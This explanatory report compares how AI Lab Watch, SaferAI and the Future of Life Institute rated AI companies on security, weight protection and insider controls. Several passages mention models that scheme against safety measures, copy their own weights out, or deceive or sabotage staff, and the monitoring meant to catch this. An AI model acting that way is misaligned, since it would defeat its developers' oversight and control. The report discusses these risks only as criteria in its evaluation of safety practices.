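xAI's scores are also getting old. The researchers wrote its report in May and June 2025 and finalised the scores by December. On 30 December, xAI updated its safety framework and stated that it complied with California's new transparency law. The encryption and access limits described in its 2026 version could be enough for the theft point in the next edition, even if xAI already had both when it scored zero.

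## AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch was a website where one analyst, Zach Stein-Perlman, scored AI companies on how well they were preparing for extreme risks from more powerful models. He launched it in April 2024 and stopped maintaining it in September 2025, so the scores reflect his views from that period. He scored Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek, as well as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but not Amazon or Zhipu.

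In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) described the project as unfunded, unconnected to any organisation and "just me", whereas the White House study and the Transparency Index had at least two people score each company. He listed actions that companies should take to make AI safer, then judged from public information how far each company had taken them. In May 2025, he published a second scorecard, and said in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025) that he had redone the content from scratch.

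### The seven categories

Stein-Perlman grouped his criteria into seven categories. He weighted each category by its importance for safety at the time and by how much the criteria could reveal about it. The scores below come from a copy of AI Lab Watch current as of 13 July 2025.

| Category and what it asks of companies | Weight | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
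| Risk assessment: test whether models have dangerous capabilities | 27% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 44% (Anthropic) |
| Scheming risk prevention: prepare for models that secretly work against safety measures to gain power | 21% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 8% (Google DeepMind) |
| Boosting safety research: publish research on extreme risks and help outside researchers | 14% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% | 68% (Anthropic) |
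| Misuse prevention: prepare to stop customers from using models to cause a catastrophe | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% (Anthropic) |
| Extreme security: prepare to protect weights and code from the most capable attackers | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% (Google DeepMind) |
| Risk information sharing: report incidents, risks and capabilities | 8% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 35% (Anthropic) |
| Planning: plan for dangerous capabilities that arrive soon | 6% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 26% (Google DeepMind) |
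| **Overall** | 100% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% | 27% (Anthropic) |

Anthropic ranked first with little more than a quarter of the available points. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek together received 28 category scores, 16 of which were zero.

### Where the points came from

Multiplying each category score by its weight and adding up the results gives a company's total. Meta scored above zero in only three categories, so its total is:

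0.27 × 1 + 0.21 × 2 + 0.14 × 28 = 0.27 + 0.42 + 3.92 = 4.61

The site rounded Meta's 4.61 points to 5%. Safety research accounted for 3.92 of those points, or 85%. Meta therefore finished ahead of xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek because it had published more research on extreme risks or given more help to outside researchers, not because of how it protects its weights. The Future of Life Institute's index has also used Stein-Perlman's tracker of companies' safety research.

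Microsoft's points came from a similar mix, with research supplying 2.10 of its 2.85 points. xAI tied with Microsoft at 3%, but it scored nothing for research and earned 2.24 of its 2.93 points by sharing information about risks. DeepSeek's category scores add up to 1.54, slightly more than the 1% on the site, probably because the published category scores are rounded.

Security hardly affected the totals because every lab scored so low on it. The highest security score, Google DeepMind's 5%, added 0.6 of a percentage point to its total. The same score would have raised Meta's total to 5.2%, which the site would still have shown as 5%. The category had enough weight to matter, since full marks would have raised Meta's total to nearly 17%, about level with OpenAI.

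The category scores changed slightly in the last edition before the site closed. Stein-Perlman raised Meta's and xAI's risk assessment scores from 1% to 6% and cut Meta's research score to 25%. He left all seven security scores unchanged.

### What a company had to do on security

Stein-Perlman asked companies to prepare to protect their weights and code "even from top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions", which is level 5 in RAND's terms. Companies did not need this level of security in 2025, but they had to be ready by the time AI greatly speeds up research and development. The requirement is broader than the Transparency Index's indicator on model theft, which covers weights but not code.

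In a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, he explained why he set the bar so high. He was considering a model that would help an AI company as much as if its employees worked ten times faster. He estimated that such a model would speed up AI progress only about threefold, because progress depends more on computing power than on labour. Preventing rivals from stealing the model immediately would give its developer some time to be careful, because the developer could otherwise not put safety first without falling behind them.

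Stein-Perlman did not think companies needed level 5 yet. But he expected it to take a couple of years to build, so a company that waited until it had a dangerous model would be too late. He wanted companies to work towards being able to switch to level 5 quickly. He said he did not know the details of cost or timing and was passing on impressions from conversations with security people.

His comments on three companies' plans give some idea of what earned points:

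- **Google DeepMind (5%)** recommended security up to roughly RAND's level 4, for models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement. Stein-Perlman found no details that made the plan credible, and DeepMind described the measures as recommendations only.
- **Anthropic (3%)** wrote that a future security standard would protect its weights from state-level attackers, but had not yet specified the standard. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman called it the only company that wanted to protect against states. He added that without more of a plan, this was hardly better than "trust us".
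- **OpenAI (0%)** listed sensible security themes, but too vaguely for an outsider to tell whether it was meeting its own standard. Stein-Perlman thought they sounded like level 2 or slightly better.

Stein-Perlman gave no points for general statements about good security. Judging from his comments, a company could earn a few points by publishing a plan to resist strong attackers, even if he doubted that it would carry out the plan. That inference does not explain why DeepMind scored higher than Anthropic, which had the more ambitious goal.

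Stein-Perlman's post did not discuss Meta, xAI, Microsoft or DeepSeek. Their zeros could mean that he found no plans or that he considered their plans too weak. The July scores predate xAI's August 2025 framework. xAI still had a zero for security in the last edition, but it isn't clear whether he had scored the framework by then.

### Whether staff access counted

Stein-Perlman's summary of the security category does not mention employees, and his table has no separate score for insider controls. But a company could hardly meet his standard without insider controls. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to work out how AI companies could reach level 5, and lists insider security as part of that level, along with cyber, physical and supply chain security.

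Stein-Perlman's criticism of Anthropic also suggests that he considered staff access important. Anthropic's security standard at the time was meant to stop most attackers, but it made an exception for insiders who could request access to systems that process model weights. He called this exception "dubious" in an AI Lab Watch post and argued that it probably covered many employees. He added that many outside attackers can hack an employee's account or computer, so a company that cannot stop its own staff from taking the weights cannot stop those outsiders either. He suspected that Anthropic had added the exception at the last minute because it could not meet the earlier version of its standard.

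This argument gives a company that trusts its employees a reason to limit their access anyway. It also explains why Stein-Perlman didn't much need a separate insider score, since he treated weak insider controls as a gap in the defence against outsiders. But because a single score covers all of security, readers can't use it to judge insider controls on their own. A company could log every use of its models and require two people to approve any copying of weights, and still score zero because it had no plan to withstand a determined foreign government.

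The scheming category also covers what happens inside a company, because its criteria include preparing for models that might scheme while employees are using them. A company might use the same logs to watch its models and its staff, but the category covers only the models.

### Missing evidence and the limits of the method

Stein-Perlman acknowledged that outsiders can learn little about a company's security. When he launched the first version, a reader objected under *Introducing AI Lab Watch* that Google had better information security than OpenAI and Anthropic because it had much more experience protecting assets. He replied that he had the same impression but found it hard to capture the quality of a company's security "with objective criteria based on public information". He asked readers to suggest criteria that would show what Google did well.

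He still thought companies should make their good practices public. In a post about a list of companies' promises on AI Lab Watch, he argued that a company that identifies a good action to take should say publicly that it is doing so and, where relevant, demonstrate it. On this view, a company that doesn't disclose a good practice has failed to do something useful, which is a reason to give it fewer points even if the practice exists.

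Security is the hardest case for this view, as he acknowledged in his later post on the subject. He wrote that even a willing company can't prove how good its security is simply by deciding to, which gives its competitors reason to suspect it of cutting corners. This is consistent with the White House study's claim that companies could safely disclose more, since announcing a security measure is much easier than proving that it works.

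Finding nothing about a company left it with a zero on the scorecard, but slightly improved its standing on the site's list of incidents, such as broken promises. The list did not feed into the scores. Under AI Lab Watch's *New page* (2024), a reader asked how much to make of the short section on Google DeepMind. Stein-Perlman answered "a bit", but warned that he lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and that people around him heard more about Anthropic. In the same discussion on another forum, he added that readers could easily read too much into the length of a section.

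Stein-Perlman also warned on the front page that some important variables were hard to measure and that most of the weights and scores were judgment calls. He endorsed "the words more than the numbers". One reader of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* asked why, given those doubts, the site showed so many numbers. He answered that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, which the front page does not explain.

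Stein-Perlman announced in a notice that, as of September 2025, he was no longer maintaining AI Lab Watch, though he might return to it or hand it to someone else. He gave no reason in the notice. He was already unsure about continuing when he launched the site in 2024. He had originally wanted it to attract attention, but realised weeks before the launch that it probably would not, and published it largely to get feedback. He wrote then that the feedback would help him decide whether to keep spending most of his time on the site or mostly drop it, and that he was looking for an institution to host it. It is unclear whether what he wrote at the launch explains his decision to stop 17 months later.

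### A category made up almost entirely of zeros

Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek all have the same score in the security category, so it can't be used to rank them. The other three companies' scores differ only slightly, ranging from 0% to 5%. The White House study, which set a much lower bar, did separate Microsoft from Meta.

Stein-Perlman used a demanding standard because he wanted to know whether companies would be ready for a particular danger, and a company with fairly good security might be no more ready for it than one with poor security. By that standard, the zeros are informative about the industry. He looked at seven leading developers and found that none had a convincing public plan to protect its most powerful future models from the strongest attackers.

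In the discussion of the new scorecard, one of the site's designers suggested that readers look at categories where scores vary most or are especially high or low. Security stands out only for its low scores, which show that something is missing across the industry but don't help someone choose between Meta and Microsoft.

The low scores do not necessarily mean the companies were careless. Stein-Perlman expected level 5 to be very expensive and to slow development, so a company that adopted it alone would become less competitive. He thought companies would need to coordinate. In the meantime, he wanted each company to state publicly what security it would consider appropriate if it had no competitors, and to admit when it fell short.

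*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, 2026), published eight months after Stein-Perlman stopped updating his site, is a first draft of a standard for level 5. It notes that private-sector approaches may be insufficient for some requirements and that government involvement may ultimately be necessary. A company could strictly limit staff access and still be far from meeting the standard.

Stein-Perlman gave security and misuse prevention the same 12% weight, although he considered the theft of model weights a much larger problem than customers misusing a model through the company's own service. He did not explain this choice. But he set the category weights partly by how much his criteria could reveal, so he may have reduced security's weight because outsiders can see so little of it.

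## SaferAI's risk-management ratings

AI Lab Watch gave Meta, xAI and Microsoft zero for security, but SaferAI found large differences between them. For security measures, SaferAI gave xAI 0%, Meta 10%, Microsoft 49% and Amazon 74%, the highest score among the twelve companies it rated. It bases each score only on the company's safety framework, so companies score higher when that document describes their security at length than when it covers the subject in a sentence.

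*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and gives written reasons for all 780 scores, one for each company on each of 65 criteria. The study dates from December 2025 but now includes notes on events in early 2026.

### The first two editions

In October 2024, SaferAI published its first ratings, which scored six companies from zero to five on how they tested their models for flaws, anticipated threats and reduced risks. Chow (2024) reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that Anthropic came first with 2.2, which SaferAI labelled "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were "weak", Meta and Mistral were "very weak", and xAI came last with zero. No company was close to "strong", which required more than four points according to SaferAI's post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*.

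SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said xAI got the lowest possible score because it had published almost nothing about risk management. The first edition of the ratings therefore treated a lack of published information as a lack of risk management. Campos hoped xAI would publish something within six months so that SaferAI could update the grade. xAI released a draft framework within that period, in February 2025.

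TIME reported that xAI rose from 0% to 18% and Meta from 14% to 22% in the second edition of the ratings, in July 2025. Anthropic scored highest, at 35%, and no company was rated above "weak". Anthropic's earlier score of 2.2 out of five, rated "moderate", would be 44% on the new scale.

The improvements are hard to interpret because SaferAI changed its method between editions. It told TIME that the new method was more detailed and that this accounted for some of the differences. It also scored different evidence. In 2024 it scored everything a company had made public, including research papers, but Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes the July edition as a review of safety frameworks. xAI's 18 points are probably due largely to its having a framework at all.

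Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for looking only at frameworks. A framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, while a research paper may describe something a company did once. Counting every publication would favour large companies, which publish more than small ones. And the documents that accompany individual models vary widely in detail, even within one company.

They illustrate the first reason with a 2022 paper in which Anthropic described searching its models for unexpected dangers. If Anthropic's current framework doesn't mention the practice, a rater can't tell whether the company still does it.

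### The four parts of the score

The 65 criteria come from an earlier framework for good AI risk management by Campos and colleagues at SaferAI, which drew on industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four parts, each worth a quarter of the total.

| Part | What a framework should contain | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI | Median of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
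| Risk identification | Known risks, a way to find new ones, and step-by-step accounts of how each could cause harm | 23% | 7% | 11% | 22% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk the company will accept, and what safeguards it requires at each level of danger | 27% | 13% | 16% | 21% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | The safeguards themselves, and checks that they keep working | 20% | 28% | 23% | 5% | 21% |
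| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object, and who audits | 15% | 24% | 22% | 16% | 20% |
| **Total** | | 21% | 18% | 18% | 16% | 18% |

Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere the lowest, 8%. SaferAI deliberately chose a demanding standard and acknowledges that other industries had decades to develop the practices it expects. It calculated that a company copying the best answer any of the twelve gave on each criterion would score 51%.

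Meta finished ahead of Microsoft and Amazon because of the first two parts. It had published scenarios of how its models could cause a catastrophe, such as by breaking into a well-protected company network without human help. xAI also did well in these parts. It described five steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, which SaferAI considered the best example in any framework. Neither Meta's scenarios nor xAI's five steps concern who can copy the model weights.

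Differences of a percentage point or two between the companies' totals mean little. The paper's appendix gives Meta 22%, Microsoft 19% and xAI 17%, each one point higher than in the main results. xAI's discrepancy seems to come from a single criterion, whether the company has named someone responsible for each risk. The main text scores xAI at 25% on this criterion, and the appendix at 75%.

### The scale

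Each criterion has seven possible scores. SaferAI spaced them more closely at the two ends because it thought the difference between no mention and a bare mention needed more precision than differences in the middle.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework does not mention the subject |
| 10% | It barely acknowledges the subject |
| 25% | It addresses the subject in part, with few details |
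| 50% | It addresses the subject moderately well, with important gaps |
| 75% | It goes into substantial detail, with minor gaps |
| 90% | It covers the subject comprehensively |
| 100% | It meets the highest possible standard |

One researcher scored the first three parts and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency. When a company revised its framework during the study, they rescored it and compared the result with the others.

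SaferAI's ratings depend heavily on wording. A company that writes "we may consider" an action scores lower than one that writes "we will". xAI's February draft committed it to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. When xAI replaced the draft in August 2025, it dropped the commitment to outside testing and wrote only that it "may" notify law enforcement. SaferAI lowered several of xAI's scores because of these changes. It noted that a company can change its public wording without changing what it does, and that xAI had given no explanation that would help outsiders tell whether its practices had changed.

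### How a company earns points for containment

Containment measures are SaferAI's term for the security controls on a model's weights and the systems that hold them. They are meant to prevent outsiders from stealing the model and the model from copying itself out. Three criteria cover them:

- **Precise description:** the framework must define the measures precisely for every level of security the company says it will need. Planned measures count as well as existing ones.
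- **Proof:** the company must show, before a model becomes dangerous, that the measures will be good enough. A process for gathering such proof earns partial credit, but no more than 50%.
- **Outside verification:** independent experts must check that the measures are good enough, for example through a security audit, and the company must explain how it chooses them.

The first two criteria, description and proof, produce a weighted average. The appendix lists the weight of description as 35%, but the companies' scores fit weights of 60% for description and 40% for proof. A company's score for outside verification replaces this average if it is higher.

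Under that last rule, a company could in principle get full marks while publishing very little about its security measures, if it committed to a rigorous audit by independent experts. SaferAI reasons that an auditor who checks actual practice can hold a company to account even without detailed public promises. None of the twelve companies benefited from the rule. Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest score for outside verification, 25%, but each averaged higher on the other two criteria.

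Without an audit, a company has to describe its measures. SaferAI lets companies remove dangerous details from their accounts of how a catastrophe might happen, and sensitive information from outside reports on safeguards against misuse. The containment criteria do not mention a similar allowance.

Two further criteria, in the analysis part, cover the company's security targets, one for a target in words and the other for a target in numbers. A target is what the security measures have to achieve, such as keeping out organised criminals, once a model reaches a certain level of danger.

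The five criteria together are worth about six of the 100 total points, with more than four for the measures and under two for the targets. Security can also count toward some of the criteria on monitoring safeguards, but those also cover other subjects.

### Amazon's security target, step by step

SaferAI scores passages from companies' documents against criteria. One criterion, on targets stated in words, requires a company to describe the security it will need to have in place at each level of danger that triggers safeguards.

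Amazon's framework has three such levels. A model reaches one of them if it could help a non-expert make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, help a moderately skilled person carry out serious cyberattacks, or replace human researchers in developing AI. If a model reaches any of them, Amazon promises security measures designed to "prevent unauthorized access to model weights or guardrails". Amazon's reason is that a malicious actor with such access could remove the guardrails and use the model's dangerous abilities.

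SaferAI accepted this as a target and noted that Amazon had linked it clearly to all three levels. But Amazon hadn't explained who counts as a malicious actor or how certain it needs to be that the measures will work, so SaferAI gave it 50%. Amazon had no numerical target, so it got 0% on the companion criterion and 25% for the pair.

G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for the security target it stated in words. It promised security that would make it "highly unlikely" for a malicious individual or organisation to obtain the model weights, and mentioned state-sponsored groups, organised crime and terrorists. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, so this comparison deserves some caution.

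Amazon doesn't explain the term "malicious actor", which could mean a foreign intelligence agency or one of Amazon's own engineers. Saying that the term includes employees would have answered part of SaferAI's criticism. But the criterion doesn't require companies to mention employees, so a company could presumably get a high score with a target that mentioned only outside attackers.

### The containment scores

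| Criterion | Amazon | Microsoft | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in words | 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Target in numbers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Measures: precise description | 90% | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| Measures: proof | 50% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Measures: outside verification | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| **Measures overall** | 74% | 49% | 10% | 0% |

Amazon's score for measures follows from the weights:

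0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 54 + 20 = 74

Amazon did well because it gave almost three pages of detail on its security, including the encryption standards it uses. It also explained how it decides internally whether its measures are good enough. Amazon scored 50% for proof, and no other company scored above 25%. It earned that score by using formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for checking that software behaves as intended, on critical parts of its security systems. SaferAI thought Amazon could probably use the same methods to show in advance that its measures would meet its target.

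Microsoft described specific measures for high-risk models, and tied them to how capable a model is. It lost most of its points on proof.

Meta scored highest of the four companies for its written security target, because it described different security for different levels of capability. At the critical level, for example, it said that "Access is strictly limited to a small number of experts". Yet it scored only 10% for its measures, which on SaferAI's scale means that it barely acknowledged them. SaferAI doesn't elaborate in its summary of the results. Together, the scores suggest that Meta had explained how tightly it would restrict access but not how it would enforce the restriction.

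xAI got zero for stating only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". This seems harsh by SaferAI's own definitions. A zero is for a subject that the framework doesn't mention, and a bare mention earns 10%. SaferAI may have decided that such a general sentence tells readers nothing about containment, which would be reasonable, but then the score no longer distinguishes a vague statement from silence. The difference is small in practice. With 10% for measures, xAI's total would have risen by less than half a point.

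The containment scores generally have little effect on the totals. Amazon's 74% added 3.2 points to its total, and Meta's 10% added 0.4. If Meta had described its security as well as Amazon did, its total would have risen from 21% to 24%. Readers comparing security need the containment scores rather than the totals, because Meta ranks above Amazon in total but far below it on containment.

### Whether insiders count

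None of SaferAI's containment criteria mentions employees. Its glossary does give "insider threat programs" as an example of a containment measure, along with encryption, access controls and network isolation. Its examples of the people these measures should stop are state actors and cybercriminals.

A company can therefore earn points for insider controls, but they aren't required. Anthropic's containment score rests partly on workforce measures, one of six categories it described in detail for its less dangerous models. SaferAI's explanation of Amazon's 74% highlights encryption, formal methods and the internal process for judging whether security is sufficient, but not the background checks, staff monitoring or two-person rules in the same appendix. A company with equally detailed encryption and no controls on its staff might have scored nearly as well.

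SaferAI seems to care about insiders, though. It criticised Anthropic for weakening its security standard on insiders in May 2025, about a week before releasing a model that required that standard. TIME reported that changes of this kind were part of the reason Anthropic's score fell in July. Campos called it "very bad process". SaferAI also said the weakening, and the lack of a justification for it, kept Anthropic from a higher score in the later study.

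This is the clearest case of an insider control affecting a SaferAI score. It involved a change to a published promise, and Anthropic staff may have had the same access to the weights before and after that change.

SaferAI's categories don't fit well when an employee misuses an internal model without copying it. Containment measures concern access to weights and infrastructure, while deployment measures are safeguards on released models, such as filters and user monitoring. Access controls could cover some internal misuse, but neither definition mentions logs of what staff ask a model to do.

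SaferAI noticed a related gap in Amazon's framework. Amazon promises not to deploy a model that crosses one of its danger levels until it has suitable safeguards. Some passages mention only public deployment, so SaferAI could not tell whether the promise also covers use inside the company. SaferAI limited Amazon's score on the criterion to 25% because of that uncertainty and because Amazon does not promise to pause development.

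One governance criterion covers employees who report that the company is breaking its own rules. Microsoft and xAI scored 75% on it, while Amazon and Meta scored 0%. Microsoft already had channels for reporting concerns anonymously and without retaliation. xAI committed to protecting whistleblowers, including those who go to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. These protections could help outsiders learn that a company's limits aren't working, although they don't limit anyone's access to a model. The four companies rank in almost the reverse of their order on containment.

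### Companies with no framework

SaferAI did not rate DeepSeek or Zhipu. Its study covers only the companies that kept the Seoul promise to publish a framework, the same twelve that METR lists. In a footnote, Stelling and colleagues name some of the companies left out, including these two and Mistral.

SaferAI used a different rule in 2024. At that time xAI had no framework and had said hardly anything about risk management, and SaferAI gave it a zero. SaferAI also rated Mistral "very weak" in the first edition but did not include it in the twelve-company study, although Mistral had since broken a promise to publish.

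SaferAI now gives a company zero on any subject its framework leaves out, and doesn't score companies that have no framework. DeepSeek and Zhipu would have scored zero on all 65 criteria, which would have shown only that neither had published a framework. Leaving them out avoids suggesting that SaferAI had found weak controls at either company.

SaferAI hopes that its ratings will push companies to improve by affecting their reputations, but it doesn't score companies without a published framework. Cohere published one and came last with 8%, while Zhipu has no score. The only pressure on a company without a framework comes from a mention in a footnote, and publishing a poor framework would put it at the bottom of the table.

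### Documents and conduct

Google DeepMind objected that the July 2025 ratings didn't "take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". Campos agreed that the company did some good safety research, but thought it scored low because it made few firm commitments in its policies.

Stelling and colleagues concede that a company may do better in practice than its framework suggests, but say their criteria cover practices they believe providers "should document publicly". They accept that detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability, but consider this part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide. They conclude that a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

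The method can also produce ratings that are too high. xAI committed in its framework to share its test results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report on the model. SaferAI cites this as an example of a company not following through. It adds that Grok 4 exceeded the danger thresholds in xAI's February draft on cybersecurity tests, and that xAI removed those thresholds from the August version.

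SaferAI checks whether a company's framework describes a process, and says it would need internal documents and test data to judge whether the process works. For example, a company could keep a commitment to outside audits but hire auditors with too little expertise or independence.

SaferAI's defence is persuasive for much of the rating. A company can say publicly who can stop a release and how much risk it will accept without helping anyone attack it. California's Senate Bill 53 has made these answers more important, since a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

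The defence is weaker for containment, where a company might have a good reason to say little. Amazon's score supports the argument in the White House study and the Transparency Index that companies could safely say more. It would be harder to argue that a company should disclose exactly which employee behaviour triggers an alarm. An audit would solve this problem, and SaferAI already gives credit for one in its scoring, but Amazon, Meta and xAI all scored 0% for outside verification.

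Another reason to be cautious about Amazon's lead is that on 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that SaferAI considers to be at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). SaferAI suggests that the leading developers may have something to learn from the others, or that companies with less capable models may face less pressure to carry out what they write, which makes an ambitious document easier to publish. The second explanation seems less convincing for Amazon's security appendix, which mostly describes controls that Amazon says it already has, though SaferAI did not check whether they exist.

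Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed SaferAI's first ratings, saying "We can't let them grade their own homework". SaferAI assigns the ratings, but each company still decides what information to provide.

### Frameworks that have changed since

Amazon's 74% still applies to its latest known framework. The other three companies have published new versions.

SaferAI scored xAI's August 2025 framework and gave its one general sentence on containment measures a zero. The 2026 version goes further, with encryption and access limits, so its containment score would presumably be higher.

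Meta's total could go down. SaferAI praised Meta for a clear commitment to stop developing a model at the critical level until it had sufficient controls, and for a clear process for deciding when to stop. Meta dropped that commitment in its April 2026 revision. The criterion on pausing is worth 3.25 points of the total, nearly as much as all the criteria on containment measures combined.

SaferAI probably scored an older version of Microsoft's framework than the February 2026 one, because it had finished its assessment by the time Anthropic published a new policy late that month.

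## How the Future of Life Institute's index weighs evidence

The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's criteria for one part of its AI Safety Index, but it considers press reports, test results and companies' answers to a questionnaire as well as safety frameworks. A panel of seven outside experts assigns the grades without using a formula. Each expert decides how much a missing document should count against a company, so two experts can give different grades for the same gap.

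The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its index since November 2024, the latest in July 2026. No winter 2026 edition had appeared by early October.

### From evidence to letters

The institute began by choosing nine companies. It consulted Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, on 11 April 2026, and considered which companies were still investing in the most capable models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The institute probably left out Microsoft and Amazon because of their models' rankings, though it doesn't discuss either company. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company had invested in advanced research for so long.

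Staff then gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026. They preferred companies' own documents, but used investigative journalism to find practices that companies had not disclosed. Newspaper reporting can therefore lower a company's grade, unlike in the White House study.

The staff sorted their findings into grading sheets covering 37 indicators in six domains. For each indicator, the sheets give a definition and a summary of the evidence on each company, often beside related passages from the European Union's code of practice and American state laws. Thirty-five of the indicators come from the previous edition, and the two new ones cover safety incidents and military use.

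| Domain | Indicators | Closest link to security or insider controls |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests of whether a model can help hackers |
| Current harms | 9 | Protection against customers retraining a model to remove its safeguards |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Containment measures, as part of "risk treatment" |
| Existential safety | 4 | Monitoring of models that a company uses internally |
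| Governance and accountability | 4 | Three indicators on whistleblowing |
| Information sharing | 10 | Reporting of serious incidents to governments |

The experts received the sheets on 3 June. Each graded only the domains that matched their expertise, giving every company one letter per domain and not grading the indicators separately. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so one expert could base a grade mostly on a single indicator that another expert barely considered.

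### A worked example of the averaging

The letter grades follow the American grade point system, in which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The institute averages the experts' grades to get a company's score in each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

Take an invented company that has published nothing about its governance. Two experts give it a D because they know of no scandals, and a third gives it an F because there is nothing to grade:

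(1.0 + 1.0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.67

The institute appears to round down when it turns scores back into letters. A D- starts at 0.7, so the company gets an F for governance although two of the three experts gave it a D. If it scored exactly 1.0 in each of the other five domains, its overall score would be:

(5 × 1.0 + 0.67) ÷ 6 = 0.94

That is a D-, but if the third expert had also given a D, the company would have scored 1.0 and received a D overall. One expert's view of a single gap in the evidence can therefore change the final grade.

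The institute does not state how it rounds scores to letter grades, but OpenAI's results are consistent with rounding down. OpenAI's six domain letters average 2.1, below its published score of 2.28, as would happen if the institute rounded the letters down but averaged the original scores. OpenAI gets a C on the institute's scorecard and in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), but the text of the institute's report gives it a C+, which starts at 2.3. In the winter 2025 edition, OpenAI received a C+ for a score of 2.31.

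The experts' individual grades are confidential, so a reader who sees a D can't tell whether they all gave a D or some gave a C and others an F. The White House study and SaferAI both give a reason for every score, while the institute quotes only selected comments from its panel.

Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it has. If the experts weighted all indicators in a domain equally, an indicator in a domain with four would count for 4.2% of the overall score, and an indicator in a domain with ten would count for 1.7%. The real figures depend on how each expert weights the indicators and could be quite different.

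### Protection of weights in the grading sheets

Risk treatment, one of the four indicators on safety frameworks, covers containment, safeguards on released models, and proof that the measures work. If weights were equal throughout, containment would make up about 1.4% of the total (1/6 × 1/4 × 1/3). Containment measures make up more than 4% of SaferAI's own ratings. SaferAI gave the institute the evidence behind its ratings, but the panel did all the scoring.

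The grading sheet for this indicator quotes the European code's security requirements. Companies that sign the code must state which attackers they are defending against and take measures against insider and other threats. The experts could therefore see a standard that mentions insiders when they graded the companies.

The summaries of the companies' policies don't follow that standard closely. The one for Google DeepMind lists which of RAND's security levels the company recommends at each level of danger. The summary for Meta covers refusals, filters, monitoring for abuse and decisions about release, but leaves out a commitment in the framework it summarises to protect Meta's weights from internal and external attackers. The sheet links to the framework, so an expert could have found the commitment, but one who relied on the summary would have thought Meta had published nothing on the subject.

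xAI's summary lists safety training, instructions built into the model's prompt, and filters. It comes from the framework of August 2025, which xAI had replaced five months before the institute stopped collecting evidence. It is unclear whether the newer text would have improved xAI's grade, but the experts should have had it.

### Watching models and watching staff

The Future of Life Institute comes closer to rating insider controls in an indicator called "Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions". It covers how a company monitors the models its own staff use, in case a model deceives people or sabotages their work. To get credit, companies need concrete plans tied to specific capability levels, and general statements about monitoring don't count.

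The indicator covers misbehaving models, but companies can use the same logs to detect misbehaving employees. Anthropic, for example, promises to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". It also describes stricter measures, such as enforcing its usage rules against every employee up to the chief executive, but only as recommendations for the industry.

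The evidence on the four companies that concern us here varies widely:

- **Meta** promises to assess regularly whether its internal use of models could cause a catastrophe, and to send summaries to the authorities where appropriate. This is a promise to assess a risk, and it doesn't limit what any employee can do.
- **xAI** and **DeepSeek** had no public plan that the institute could find.
- **Zhipu** had no public plan either, but told the institute in its survey response that it logs all inputs and outputs from internal use and retains them.

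In its answer, Zhipu described a usage log, one of the basic insider controls. It also reported a formal process for managing the risks of internal use, with looser requirements than for models it releases. The other four ratings would have missed this because they didn't cover Zhipu. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that the log exists, and Zhipu's answer doesn't show who reads it.

Another indicator in the same domain, on strategy for extreme risks, calls for reliable protocols to prevent insiders from "using superintelligent systems to seize political power". It also calls for a detailed plan to defend against terrorists and well-resourced states before a company develops critically dangerous systems. The summaries for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu describe no such protocol or plan. These are two items on a long list that also includes controlling superintelligent AI and dealing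 with mass unemployment, so an expert might hardly consider them when choosing a grade.

### Why whistleblowing counts for more

Three of the four governance indicators concern employees who report safety problems. They cover whether outsiders can read a company's whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and whether employees can use it without fear. With equal weights, the three would make up 12.5% of the overall score, about nine times containment's share.

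Whistleblowing policies don't limit access to the weights, but the index's emphasis on them makes some sense because it depends on public evidence. Outsiders can read a policy and follow a dispute in the press, but they can't inspect a company's access logs.

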